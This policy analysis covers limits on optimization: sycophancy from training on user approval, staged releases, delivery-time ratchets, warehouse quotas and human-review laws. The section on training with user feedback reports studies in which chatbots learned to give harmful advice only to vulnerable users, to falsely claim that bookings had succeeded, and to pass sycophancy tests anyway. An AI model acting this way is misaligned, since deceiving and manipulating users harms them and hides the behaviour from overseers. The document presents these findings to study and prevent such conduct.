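A slower release might not have helped, because OpenAI had already run an A/B test and misread it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The new training signal rewarded much the same kind of approval, so a longer test would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. A test can detect overoptimization only if it measures something the system isn't trained to increase.

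Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it also could not isolate the cause and could conclude only that each change may have contributed. OpenAI tests adjustments separately and then evaluates the combined model. With three changes, this leaves the three possible pairs untested, so if the combined model misbehaves, the tests don't show which combination is responsible.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy to its release tests. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates with their known limitations, and sometimes offer new models first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. An alpha phase is a small staged release, though people who volunteer to try a new chatbot may be unusually keen on it. These commitments were voluntary, and none set a minimum time between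 a trial and a full release.

### Training on users' approval

Meta had a similar experience with its own chatbot. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They then trained three versions of a language model, each with a different weight on the predicted hearts, and compared them on at least a million prompts each from live users.

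| Version | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

The aggressive version gained about one extra heart for every 3,600 replies. Its helpfulness scores fell further than the moderate version's, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both. Although the weight on helpfulness never changed, its share of the total fell from 70% to 54% in the aggressive version. OpenAI suspected this kind of dilution in GPT-4o.

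Optimizing harder for hearts also led the model to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, which probably explains why the model learned to say goodbye. The KL penalty used in training did not prevent this.

Han and colleagues could predict unusually well how users would respond to a release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta could therefore reject a version that users would like less before releasing it. A sycophantic version would pass this check, so Han and colleagues recommend using the check only alongside tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

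Approval can also rise because a model exploits a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within a few rounds, a model that had started out safe was encouraging drug use in users who wanted encouragement. The model also told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

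In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

A staged release could easily miss this too. Suppose a trial covers 2 million people, of whom 40,000 are vulnerable, and the change lowers each vulnerable person's well-being by half a standard deviation (SD) while improving their thumbs-up ratings. Average well-being across the trial falls by only 0.01 SD, and the platform would need survey answers from about 160,000 people in each group to detect that. If it knew which users were vulnerable, surveying 64 of them in each group would be enough.

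Attempts to repair the training had mixed results. Adding safety data improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead nudged users not to book.

The simulated users were themselves language models, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the users' feedback was unrealistic. The chatbots were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that ordinary training on approval can produce such targeting, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

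Later research has complicated the explanation that approval causes sycophancy:

- Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human judgments about chatbot answers. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one only slightly more often than the reverse, by between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points, and often where agreement was appropriate. Placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.
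- Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Models were already about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

Neither study tested thumbs-up ratings from live users, so OpenAI's explanation may still be right about GPT-4o. But a rule that slowed only changes to reward weights would miss other changes that could cause the same problem, including new training data and new uses of memory, both of which were part of OpenAI's update.

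Relying on users to notice problems would also be unwise. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an experimental study, found that sycophantic chatbots made participants more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it, yet participants trusted those chatbots more.

### Ways to slow a change

Laws and company practices can apply before, during or after a release. The table shows how several kinds of rule would apply to the platform with 100 million users, assuming a harmful change takes six months of use to notice.

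| Rule | Who has the new version at first | Exposure in user-months |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | 2% of users | 12 million |
| Six-month waiting period | Nobody | 600 million, starting six months later |
| Approval by a regulator | Nobody until the regulator agrees | None if the regulator spots the harm, otherwise 600 million |
| Risk assessment by the company | Nobody until the company finishes it | None if the company spots the harm and acts, otherwise 600 million |
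| Filing after release | Everyone | 600 million |
| Holdout of 2% | The other 98% | 588 million |
| Duty to reverse | Everyone | 600 million, plus 100 million for each month that reversal takes |

A waiting period only postpones the harm unless someone uses the time to test the change. Requiring approval gives the decision to an outsider, who needs enough expertise and data to find what the company missed. It also gives a regulator power over what people see, which is a serious objection when the regulator answers to a government with an interest in the news. A duty to reverse a change doesn't delay it, but it requires a working copy of the old version and a clear rule for when to restore it.

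### Assessment before release

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to carry out risk assessments at least once a year, and also before deploying any functionality likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The article sets no waiting period and does not require the Commission's approval, so a platform could launch the day after finishing its assessment.

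The Commission has used this duty to get a feature withdrawn. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite's rewards programme, which let users earn points for activities such as watching videos. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*, TikTok had launched the programme without the required assessment and suspended it soon after the proceedings opened. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) announced that on 5 August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The programme was easier to identify and remove than a new weight in a ranking formula because it was a separate, visible feature.

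The duty has been less effective against X. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X, in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. Users had been able to make Grok produce sexualized images of real people, including children. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's functions before deploying them. It also extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

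The Grok investigation was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse images as a low risk. Companies decide which systems their reports cover, and Vergnolle wants the European Commission to make clear that they cannot leave out services built into the platform.

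An assessment can also be too coarse to reveal the effect of a change. Isola notes that TikTok's 2025 report gave one set of ratings to a category of "online engagement risks", including extended use, social comparison and repeated exposure to similar videos. If a new formula doubled repeated exposure and changed nothing else in the category, the overall rating might stay the same.

Britain's threshold is lower than the EU's. Under the Online Safety Act, services must update the relevant risk assessment before changing their systems, according to the Open Rights Group's *Free expression online*. Draft guidance from Ofcom, the communications regulator, calls for a new assessment before any "significant change" to a service, and Shoosmiths' *Ensuring online safety for children* describes a similar requirement in the guidance on children. A new ranking formula is more likely to count as significant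 than as critical, the EU's standard. But under both regimes, the company first judges for itself whether its change crosses the threshold.

### Filing after release in China

China requires companies to register some recommendation algorithms with the government. Under Article 24 of the rules translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file within 10 working days of starting the service. The filing includes the type of algorithm, where the company uses it and the company's own assessment. If this information changes, the company has 10 working days to update it.

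Filing gives the authorities a record but does not delay a release. On a platform with 100 million users, a two-week delay in reporting means about 46 million user-months of exposure before the regulator learns of the change. A company might not have to report a new weight if the type of algorithm and the other filed details stayed the same.

Other articles are stronger, such as Article 8, which forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption. Officials can order a company to correct a violation. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend its information updates and fine it up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000). The suspension is the more serious threat, because the fine is trivial for a large platform.

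### What a twelve-month holdout does

Under the Knight-Georgetown Institute's model bill, everyone outside the twelve-month holdout group could get a new design at once. The holdout protects only a small group from the change, so it barely reduces exposure, unlike a trial in which only a small group gets the change.

A two-week test can easily miss slow effects that may be clear after a year, such as users tiring of a feed or coming to depend on it. The bill would apply the requirement to all changes in a recommender's design, so a platform couldn't avoid it by calling a change minor.

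But one holdout cannot show which change caused the harm. If a platform makes 50 changes in a year, comparing the holdout with everyone else reveals only the combined effect of all 50. Several holdout groups that started at different times would help, but they would keep more people on old versions.

Platforms would publish the comparison once a year. A harmful change made just after one report could affect 98 million people for 12 months before the public saw any figures. The platform would probably know sooner, but the bill does not require it to reverse a change the holdout shows to be harmful.

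### A limit on the rate itself

Article 34 of the DSA, China's provisions and the model bill all impose duties related to changes in a formula, but none limits how often the formula may change or how much it may change in a month.

If a platform plans to double the relative weight of replies but limits increases to 10% a month, it can make 77% of the planned increase by the sixth month. If harm is proportional to the increase so far and still takes six months to notice, total exposure is equivalent to about 250 million user-months at the doubled weight. That is less than half the 600 million from an immediate change, but about 20 times the exposure from a trial on 2% of users.

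The one advantage of a gradual change over a small trial is that it can reveal harms that appear only when everyone has the new formula. After Facebook's 2018 ranking change, publishers and politicians learned to provoke the interactions it rewarded. A trial on 2% of users would have missed this, because no newspaper would rewrite its headlines for so few readers. A slow change across the whole platform would have given researchers time to see publishers adapting.

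Slow changes are also harder to notice. If a feed shows slightly more angry posts each month, comparing it with last month's feed reveals very little. A rate limit therefore works better with a long-term holdout, which keeps the original version for comparison.

A limit on weights would be less useful for chatbots, since a small change in training can greatly alter behavior. A limit on how much the model's answers may change between versions would serve the purpose better. It would still have to cover the total change over many updates, because small changes can add up to a large one.

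### When the change is a repair

The main objection to slowing changes is that it delays repairs. If OpenAI had had to wait six months before withdrawing its sycophantic model, exposure could have grown from 67 million user-months to about 3 billion.

Allowing an immediate return to the previous version would prevent that outcome, and such a return is less risky than most changes because people have already used that version. But this would not cover every useful repair. OpenAI's new system prompt on Sunday night had little testing, and the company reported that it quickly reduced much of the harm. A sensible rule would allow temporary emergency changes like this one and require a proper test before they became permanent.

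Holdouts create a different problem when the change is a repair, because the people kept on the old version don't get it. The harm can be serious. TikTok's control group, for example, went without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

The model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute would allow, but not require, a state's attorney general to exempt some repairs from the holdout requirement. A repair would qualify if it reduced or prevented "direct and immediate harms to users" without increasing engagement or revenue. The platform could then give the repair to everyone, including the holdout group.

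The condition on engagement would stop a platform from presenting a profitable change as a safety measure, but it could also exclude real repairs, because people may use an app more once it stops upsetting them. A platform also often cannot know how a repair will affect engagement until it tests it, so it might have to withhold the repair from some users to find out whether it is allowed to give the repair to everyone.

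## Limits on work quotas and pace set by algorithms

A delivery platform's time limits can tighten for years without any change to the formula that sets them. The software sets each limit by predicting the delivery time from how long similar deliveries took. Riders hurry to meet the limit, and their faster times go into the next prediction. A rule that slowed changes to the formula would not prevent this. Warehouse software can raise the number of items a worker must pick each hour in the same way.

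### A worked example of the ratchet

Suppose a platform allows 40 minutes for a 3-kilometer delivery. Collecting the meal and handing it over take 20 minutes, which leaves 20 for riding, at an easy 9 km/h. Riders settle on a pace at which the average trip takes exactly 40 minutes. Because elevator waits and traffic vary, a trip is equally likely to take 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 minutes.

Each month the platform sets a new limit from the latest times, and riders adjust to it. The table compares four ways of setting the limit.

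| Limit in minutes | Fastest fifth of trips | Average trip | Average trip, when riders aim to be 2 minutes early | Fastest fifth, with a floor of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| First update | 36 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Second update | 32 | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| Third update | 28 | 40 | 34 | 32 |
| Fourth update | 24 | 40 | 32 | 32 |

The first rule requires all riders to match the luckiest trips. They need to average 15 km/h after two updates and 22.5 km/h after three. After four they would need to average 45 km/h, far above China's 25 km/h legal limit for e-bikes.

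A time limit based on the average stays at 40 as long as riders only just meet it. But if the platform fines them for being late, they will aim to arrive early, which lowers the average and so the limit. Using a middle value therefore keeps the limit from shrinking only if the platform calculates it from trips that the limit did not already speed up. A fixed floor on the limit works however riders respond, though someone has to choose it well.

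Actual delivery time limits have fallen in a similar way. Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* translates a September 2020 report in the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, which found that the longest time allowed for a 3-kilometer delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Better routes and more riders could explain part of the fall, but one Shanghai rider told the magazine he rode against traffic on almost every order, which he thought saved him five minutes each time. If such trips are used to predict future delivery times, riders who obey the law will look slow by comparison.

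### China's rule against the "strictest algorithm"

*Renwu*'s article drew on dozens of interviews with riders, company employees and academics (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). It described riders speeding and running red lights to avoid heavy fines from Meituan and Ele.me, the two largest delivery platforms. On 26 July 2021, seven national bodies, led by the market regulator, issued guidance in response to public concern about riders' conditions.

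Under the guidance, platforms may not use the "strictest algorithm" as an assessment requirement. They must set targets for the number of orders, punctuality and time online by 算法取中, literally "taking the middle of the algorithm", and relax delivery deadlines appropriately. They must also publish planned changes to assessments in advance and consult riders and unions. After a rider has delivered continuously for four hours, the system should warn them about fatigue and send them no new orders for 20 minutes.

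The guidance officially limits how hard platforms may optimize. They may still measure punctuality, but they may not demand as much as their data suggest they could get. Using the middle value rules out the most extreme options, as a quantilizer does, but a quantilizer's baseline is fixed, while the middle of riders' recent performance shifts when they speed up. The guidance also does not define the middle, so a platform could use the median of all trips or only of its best riders' trips.

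TechNode's *China vows to improve food delivery labor rights* (2021) notes that such guidelines are not legally binding until regulations implement them. In November 2021, more than a dozen riders told AFP that little had changed (Seow and Zhang, 2021). One had delivered a meal on time, but a glitch recorded him as late and the system took half his earnings from the order. In its critical report *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), the Hong Kong labor-rights group China Labour Bulletin described the companies' response to regulation as passive.

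### From fines to points

In 2022, Meituan began replacing late fines with a star rating for some of its dedicated riders. In December 2024, it started a trial for freelance riders in the city of Quanzhou that deducted points for lateness and added them for punctuality. The later version works like points on a driving licence (赵, 2026, *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*). A rider who is late too often must take training or temporarily stops receiving orders.

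TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024) describes Meituan's promise to finish the change by the end of 2025. On 26 November 2026, China's official trade union federation announced that Meituan and Taobao Flash, the successor to Ele.me, had completely ended deductions for late deliveries. The federation had reached agreements on algorithms and work rules with 18 platforms in delivery, ride-hailing, trucking and parcels, covering more than 25 million workers.

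Ending a fine for lateness reduces the pressure to meet a delivery deadline but doesn't change the deadline. How much the pressure falls depends on how the points system affects riders' earnings. 秦 (2026), in *为平台取消超时罚款叫好*, a commentary that welcomes the change, notes that punctuality still affects which riders get orders first and how large their rewards are. Suppose a rider earns 300 yuan a day and loses a day's work after ten late deliveries. Each late delivery then costs him 30 yuan on average, which could be as much as the old fine. The main advantage is that he can wait at a red light without losing money that day. 秦 also warns that local delivery stations might keep making the deductions under another name.

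### More time for each order

Since the summer of 2026, platforms have also begun to pause delivery countdowns at red lights. Meituan combines live signal data from the traffic police with a rider's position and route, then extends the rider's time limit by the time spent waiting. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports that the first trial began in Suzhou on 31 July and reached parts of Beijing two weeks later.

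By 5 November the system had added an average of 45 seconds to each of 4.24 million orders in Beijing, according to company figures in *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (邢 and 张, 2026). It does not yet cover every junction, and riders have to use Meituan's own navigation to benefit. The gain is small compared with other delays. A JD rider in Tianjin said that walking into and out of a housing compound that barred scooters used to take at least 20 minutes (Xinhua, *From algorithms to social protection*, 2026). Meituan now also adds time automatically in more than 30 other situations, such as when a restaurant is slow (China National Radio, 2026).

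Lowering the assumed riding speed could matter more than stopping the clock at red lights. In December 2025 the national market regulator recommended that platforms calculate delivery times at no more than 15 km/h; some had used 25 km/h (Cheng, 2025, in *New rules for food delivery sector*). For a 3 km trip, that change raises the calculated riding time from 7.2 minutes to 12. The extra 4.8 minutes is more than six times the average gain from the red-light pauses.

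Shanghai has a minimum like the one in the example. Under a 2023 industry code, platforms should allow at least 30 minutes for deliveries of up to 3 kilometers and at least 45 minutes for those between 3 and 5. 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply from the city's market regulator to a local legislator, says that the main platforms have adopted the 30-minute minimum. It adds that no national or local law sets specific delivery times. The minimum is also fairly low, since the time limit for 3 kilometers that caused the outcry in 2020 was 38 minutes, eight minutes longer.

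Another safeguard changes the data the software learns from. In 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Administration for Market Regulation reported that platforms had removed unusually fast trips and trips involving traffic violations from their samples. In the example where riders aim to be two minutes early, dropping the fastest fifth of trips would cut the drift from two minutes per update to one. This approach needs no fixed numerical limit, but an inspector would have to see the training data to check it.

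If one platform allows 35 minutes for a delivery and its rival promises 25, the first may lose customers. 赵 describes this fear of losing out by reforming first. No single platform can solve the problem, but an industry-wide minimum time per order can. Taobao Flash told 邢 and 张 that such a minimum would stop platforms from competing to shorten delivery times.

### Forced rest

Rules on rest limit how long a rider works, whatever his pace. They have become looser in practice than the guidance of 2021. In 2024, 上海市市场监督管理局 said the city's main platforms were following the rule of a 20-minute pause after four hours. Its reply of May 2026 describes something weaker:

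| Source of the rule | Reminder to rest | Forced break |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 guidance | After 4 hours | 20 minutes without new orders after 4 hours |
| Taobao Flash, 2026 | After 4 hours | 20 minutes offline after 11 hours |
| Meituan, 2026 | After 8 hours, then every hour | Offline after 12 hours |

China's food delivery platforms announced mandatory breaks in December 2024, after a 55-year-old rider collapsed and died in Hangzhou (Caixin, *China's Food Delivery Giants to Introduce Mandatory Rest Breaks for Riders*, 2024). A 12-hour daily limit prevents only the longest workdays, and it may not prevent even those, because a rider logged out of one app can open another.

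### American warehouse quotas

American states regulate work pace mainly by requiring employers to disclose quotas. California's AB 701, passed in 2021 and in force since January 2022, was the first such law, according to Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*. Large warehouse employers must tell each worker in writing what quotas apply, including the number of tasks per hour, and what discipline may follow from missing them. The law also forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or complying with safety rules.

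New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in force since June 2023, has much the same two parts. It also lets workers request records of their own speed, so they can check any warning they receive.

Rhode Island became the seventh state with such a law in 2026, according to the Teamsters (2026), the union that campaigned for it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Ogletree Deakins). It counts reasonable walking time to the bathroom as part of the break (Rhode Island General Assembly). It also requires written notice two days before a new quota applies, which is enough time for workers to learn the quota but far too little to find out whether the new pace injures people.

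The ban on quotas that prevent breaks limits pace, but the limit depends on how fast the worker is. Suppose an eight-hour paid shift includes two ten-minute rests and ten minutes for the bathroom, which leaves 450 minutes of work. A quota of 120 items an hour comes to 960 items per shift. Someone who packs two items a minute would need all 480 minutes and could take no breaks, while someone who packs 2.4 a minute would finish in 400. An employer could cite the faster worker as proof that the quota allows breaks, and could then raise the quota as workers speed up. A state could prevent this by requiring that a worker of average speed, working at a pace that does not raise injury rates, can meet the quota with all breaks taken.

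### California's case against Amazon

In May 2024, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5,901,700 for failing to provide written notice of quotas at two warehouses east of Los Angeles (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million*, 2024). The commissioner counted 59,017 violations at $100 each, 46,697 of them at one warehouse in Moreno Valley (404 Media, *California fines Amazon $6 million for 59,017 separate warehouse violations*).

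Amazon argued that it needed no quota system because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner replied that the law covers any speed that workers must reach to avoid discipline. Comparison with peers can be the purest form of the ratchet. If managers warn the slowest five of every hundred workers each week, and everyone then works 10% faster, five still get a warning. The employer has no fixed number to disclose in advance, and no pace would spare everyone a warning. One worker at the Moreno Valley warehouse said she had received a written warning for missing the rate by one point without knowing what the target was (Athrappully (2024)).

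Weber's *California fines Amazon nearly $6M, alleging illegal work quotas at 2 warehouses* reports that Amazon said it had no fixed quotas and appealed. News reports do not seem to have covered a ruling on the appeal. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* explains that the commissioner's office had first contacted more than 1,000 employers and offered them a chance to correct their practices. By June 2024, five employers, including Amazon, had been fined a total of $7.8 million for failing to describe quotas in writing.

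These fines enforce disclosure. None required a finding that a quota was too fast, so the stronger part of the law remains largely untested. Amazon could comply with the notice rule by telling workers their quotas in writing and keeping the same pace.

### Injuries before and after

Good evidence on how pace limits affect injuries would come from comparing similar workplaces with and without a limit over the same months. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AB 701, New York's law or China's guidance.

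In 2017, before China's guidance, Shanghai had 117 traffic accidents involving food and parcel couriers, which killed nine people and injured 134, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020). Without matching figures for later years and for the number of trips, it is unclear whether riding became safer. One rider told China Daily that he used to carry up to 12 orders at a time and now carries six or seven, with more reasonable time limits. This is a single account in an official newspaper, and several rules changed at once, so it is hard to attribute the change to the guidance.

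By August 2025, Meituan had replaced fines with points in 22 cities, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* (2025). It could probably use its own records to find out whether the switch affected insurance claims, by comparing claims per million deliveries in those cities with claims in cities that still had fines, before and after the switch.

The best American evidence comes from an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria. A Senate committee's staff reported in December 2024 that the study had linked faster work to more injuries. It examined a period during the pandemic when Amazon paused discipline for slow work, and recommended making the pause permanent. Amazon did not, and said a later internal review had found the study's analysis invalid. The pause was close to a good experiment, but many other things changed in warehouses in 2020, and outsiders cannot rerun either analysis.

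### Pay, prices and speed

The usual objection to slower targets is that workers will earn less or customers will pay more. Investors appeared to expect some cost. Meituan lost about $60 billion in market value in the two days around the 2021 guidance, though Pekingnology also cites wider alarm about Chinese technology companies.

Riders paid by the order can lose income if they slow down. Suppose a rider makes four deliveries an hour at 5 yuan each. He is late for 4% of them and pays a 10-yuan fine each time, so fines cost him an average of 0.40 yuan per order and he keeps 18.40 yuan an hour. If the fines end and he slows down by 10%, he makes 3.6 deliveries an hour and earns 18 yuan. He loses about 2%, much less than the 10% implied by the objection. A rider who was never late would lose the full 10% if he slowed down as much, but he has less reason to do so.

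Removing the fines might not slow riders down at all. Sina Online notes that riders also break traffic rules to fit in more orders, and payment by the order would still reward this. A minimum hourly wage would weaken that incentive. According to 赵, the ride-hailing companies Didi and T3 wrote the local minimum into their agreements with the union federation.

So far, delivery seems to have slowed very little. Yongpai's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), a Ningbo news report, says that late deliveries rose by about 0.8% in some trial cities after the fines ended, while complaints fell by 12%. The report does not specify who collected the figures or whether 0.8% means percentage points. If 4% of orders were late before, a 0.8% rise would bring that share to 4.03%, while a rise of 0.8 percentage points would bring it to 4.8%, or a fifth more late orders. Even the larger rise would be modest, but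 the report includes no comparison with other cities.

Platforms can also give riders more time without promising customers a later meal. A Meituan manager told 韩 (2026), in *骑手不需再为等灯延时买单*, that stopping the clock at red lights changes the time used to assess riders but not the delivery estimate given to customers. He said most customers noticed no difference and some riders took more orders. Other changes reduce the time a delivery takes. 云飞 (2026) reports in *美团推进算法治理优化* that riders' waiting time per order fell by 18% from a year earlier in a trial that gave restaurants a free device for reporting when meals were ready. These figures come from Meituan, which chose which ones to release.

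Forecasts of large price increases need care because they often concern a different rule. *Amazon warns Mamdani-backed delivery mandate could cost NYC households hundreds every year* (Altus, 2026) reports Amazon's prediction that a New York City bill would cost each household $664 a year. That bill concerns who employs delivery drivers, so the forecast does not estimate the cost of a slower pace. If the rider slowed down by a full 10% and saved nothing on fines, his fee would have to rise from 5 yuan to about 5.56 to keep his hourly pay the same. The customer would pay less than 2% more for a 30-yuan meal.

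## Decisions reserved for human judgment

A delivery rider who falls behind can lose his account as well as his bonus. Software can close the account, refuse a loan or reject a request for medical treatment within seconds. Some laws therefore reserve such decisions for people. Under these laws, a system may score a case or recommend an outcome, but its score alone cannot decide the case.

The baseline here is what a person would decide without the score. Suppose a manager who read 100 riders' files would dismiss 10 of them, while software built to reduce late deliveries flags all 100. If the software acted alone, it would dismiss everyone, a KL divergence from the baseline of log 10, or 2.3 nats per rider. If the manager reviews the flags, the divergence is still 2.0 nats when he confirms 95 of them, but 0.15 when he confirms 30. The strength of this limit depends on how people respond to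 advice, so unlike a quantilizer's, it can't be calculated from the text of the rule.

### Sole reliance, later review and closed decisions

If the law bans relying solely on software, a platform cannot dismiss a rider unless a person takes a real part in the decision. If the rider instead has a right to later review, software can dismiss him immediately, and a person looks at the case only if the rider asks. If the law bars automating the decision, a manager has to make it, and the platform cannot avoid this through a clause in the rider's contract. Most laws of this last kind still let software advise the manager.

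| Rule | Form | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Ban on sole reliance, with exceptions | Advise, or decide alone under an exception |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A–22D | Mainly a right to later review | Make most decisions alone, with safeguards |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Suspension and dismissal closed to automation | Flag riders, assign orders, set pay |
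| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Right to later review | Decide other matters first |
| California SB 1120 | Medical denials closed to automation | Approve requests, sort and summarize files |

Later review helps only those who ask for it. KFF, a health policy research group, found that private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage program denied about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals, so appeals overturned fewer than one denial in ten. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate can't be applied to all denials, but some patients who would have won probably never appealed.

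### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. DPO Centre's *Article 22* reprints the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A lender that qualifies for an exception can therefore automate its refusals and offer review afterwards.

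The word "solely" looks easy to evade, since a company could have a clerk click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sold that score to banks. A woman whom a bank had refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

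The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, the applicant would have no effective protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

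This test depends on how much the score influences the outcome, which is close to optimization strength. The court did not say where strong reliance begins. A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores clearly relies on them strongly, but one that refuses 60% may not, especially if any careful lender would have refused many of those applicants.

Ride-hailing drivers have used Article 22 to challenge nominal human review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard from drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the decisions. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had or that anyone had spoken to the drivers.

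Britain has written a similar idea into law but weakened the ban. It has replaced Article 22 with four new articles (Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*). Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement" (Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*). Earlier guidance described a process that excludes any human influence on the outcome (ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*), so a decision that a clerk approved with a click might not have counted. But the new articles also allow most significant automated decisions, provided that people can obtain human intervention afterwards. The strict ban remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

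The EU may loosen Article 22 too. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws, would turn the right into a list of cases where automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. For example, an online lender could call an instant automated refusal "necessary" even if it had staff who could have decided.

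The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition (Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*). A compromise by the Council presidency, which chairs the member states' negotiations, would also keep it but accept the wider reading of "necessary" (Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026)). Member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026)). Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects Parliament's position in February. The existing Article 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

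### The Platform Work Directive

Article 10(5) of EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, requires "a human being" to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through an app, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for consent or contracts. It covers self-employed riders as well as employees.

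Article 11 adds a right to later review. A platform must explain any decision that an automated system took or supported, and must give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. It must also correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks of making it. These deadlines are poorly matched, because a rider who asks for a review ten days after the decision could get an on-time reply ten days after the deadline for correction.

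The directive lets software assign orders and set pay. If a platform's software cut a rider's offers from 20 a day to two, he would lose most of his income while his account stayed open. A court would have to decide whether that was a decision of equivalent detriment. Article 12 separately forbids automated systems that put "undue pressure" on employed platform workers. That ban might cover some of the quotas and time limits that software sets.

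Breaking the rules on algorithmic management carries the same maximum fine as a serious GDPR violation, €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules are in a directive, which takes effect through national laws, and only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the deadline of 2 December 2026. According to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), about ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labor laws.

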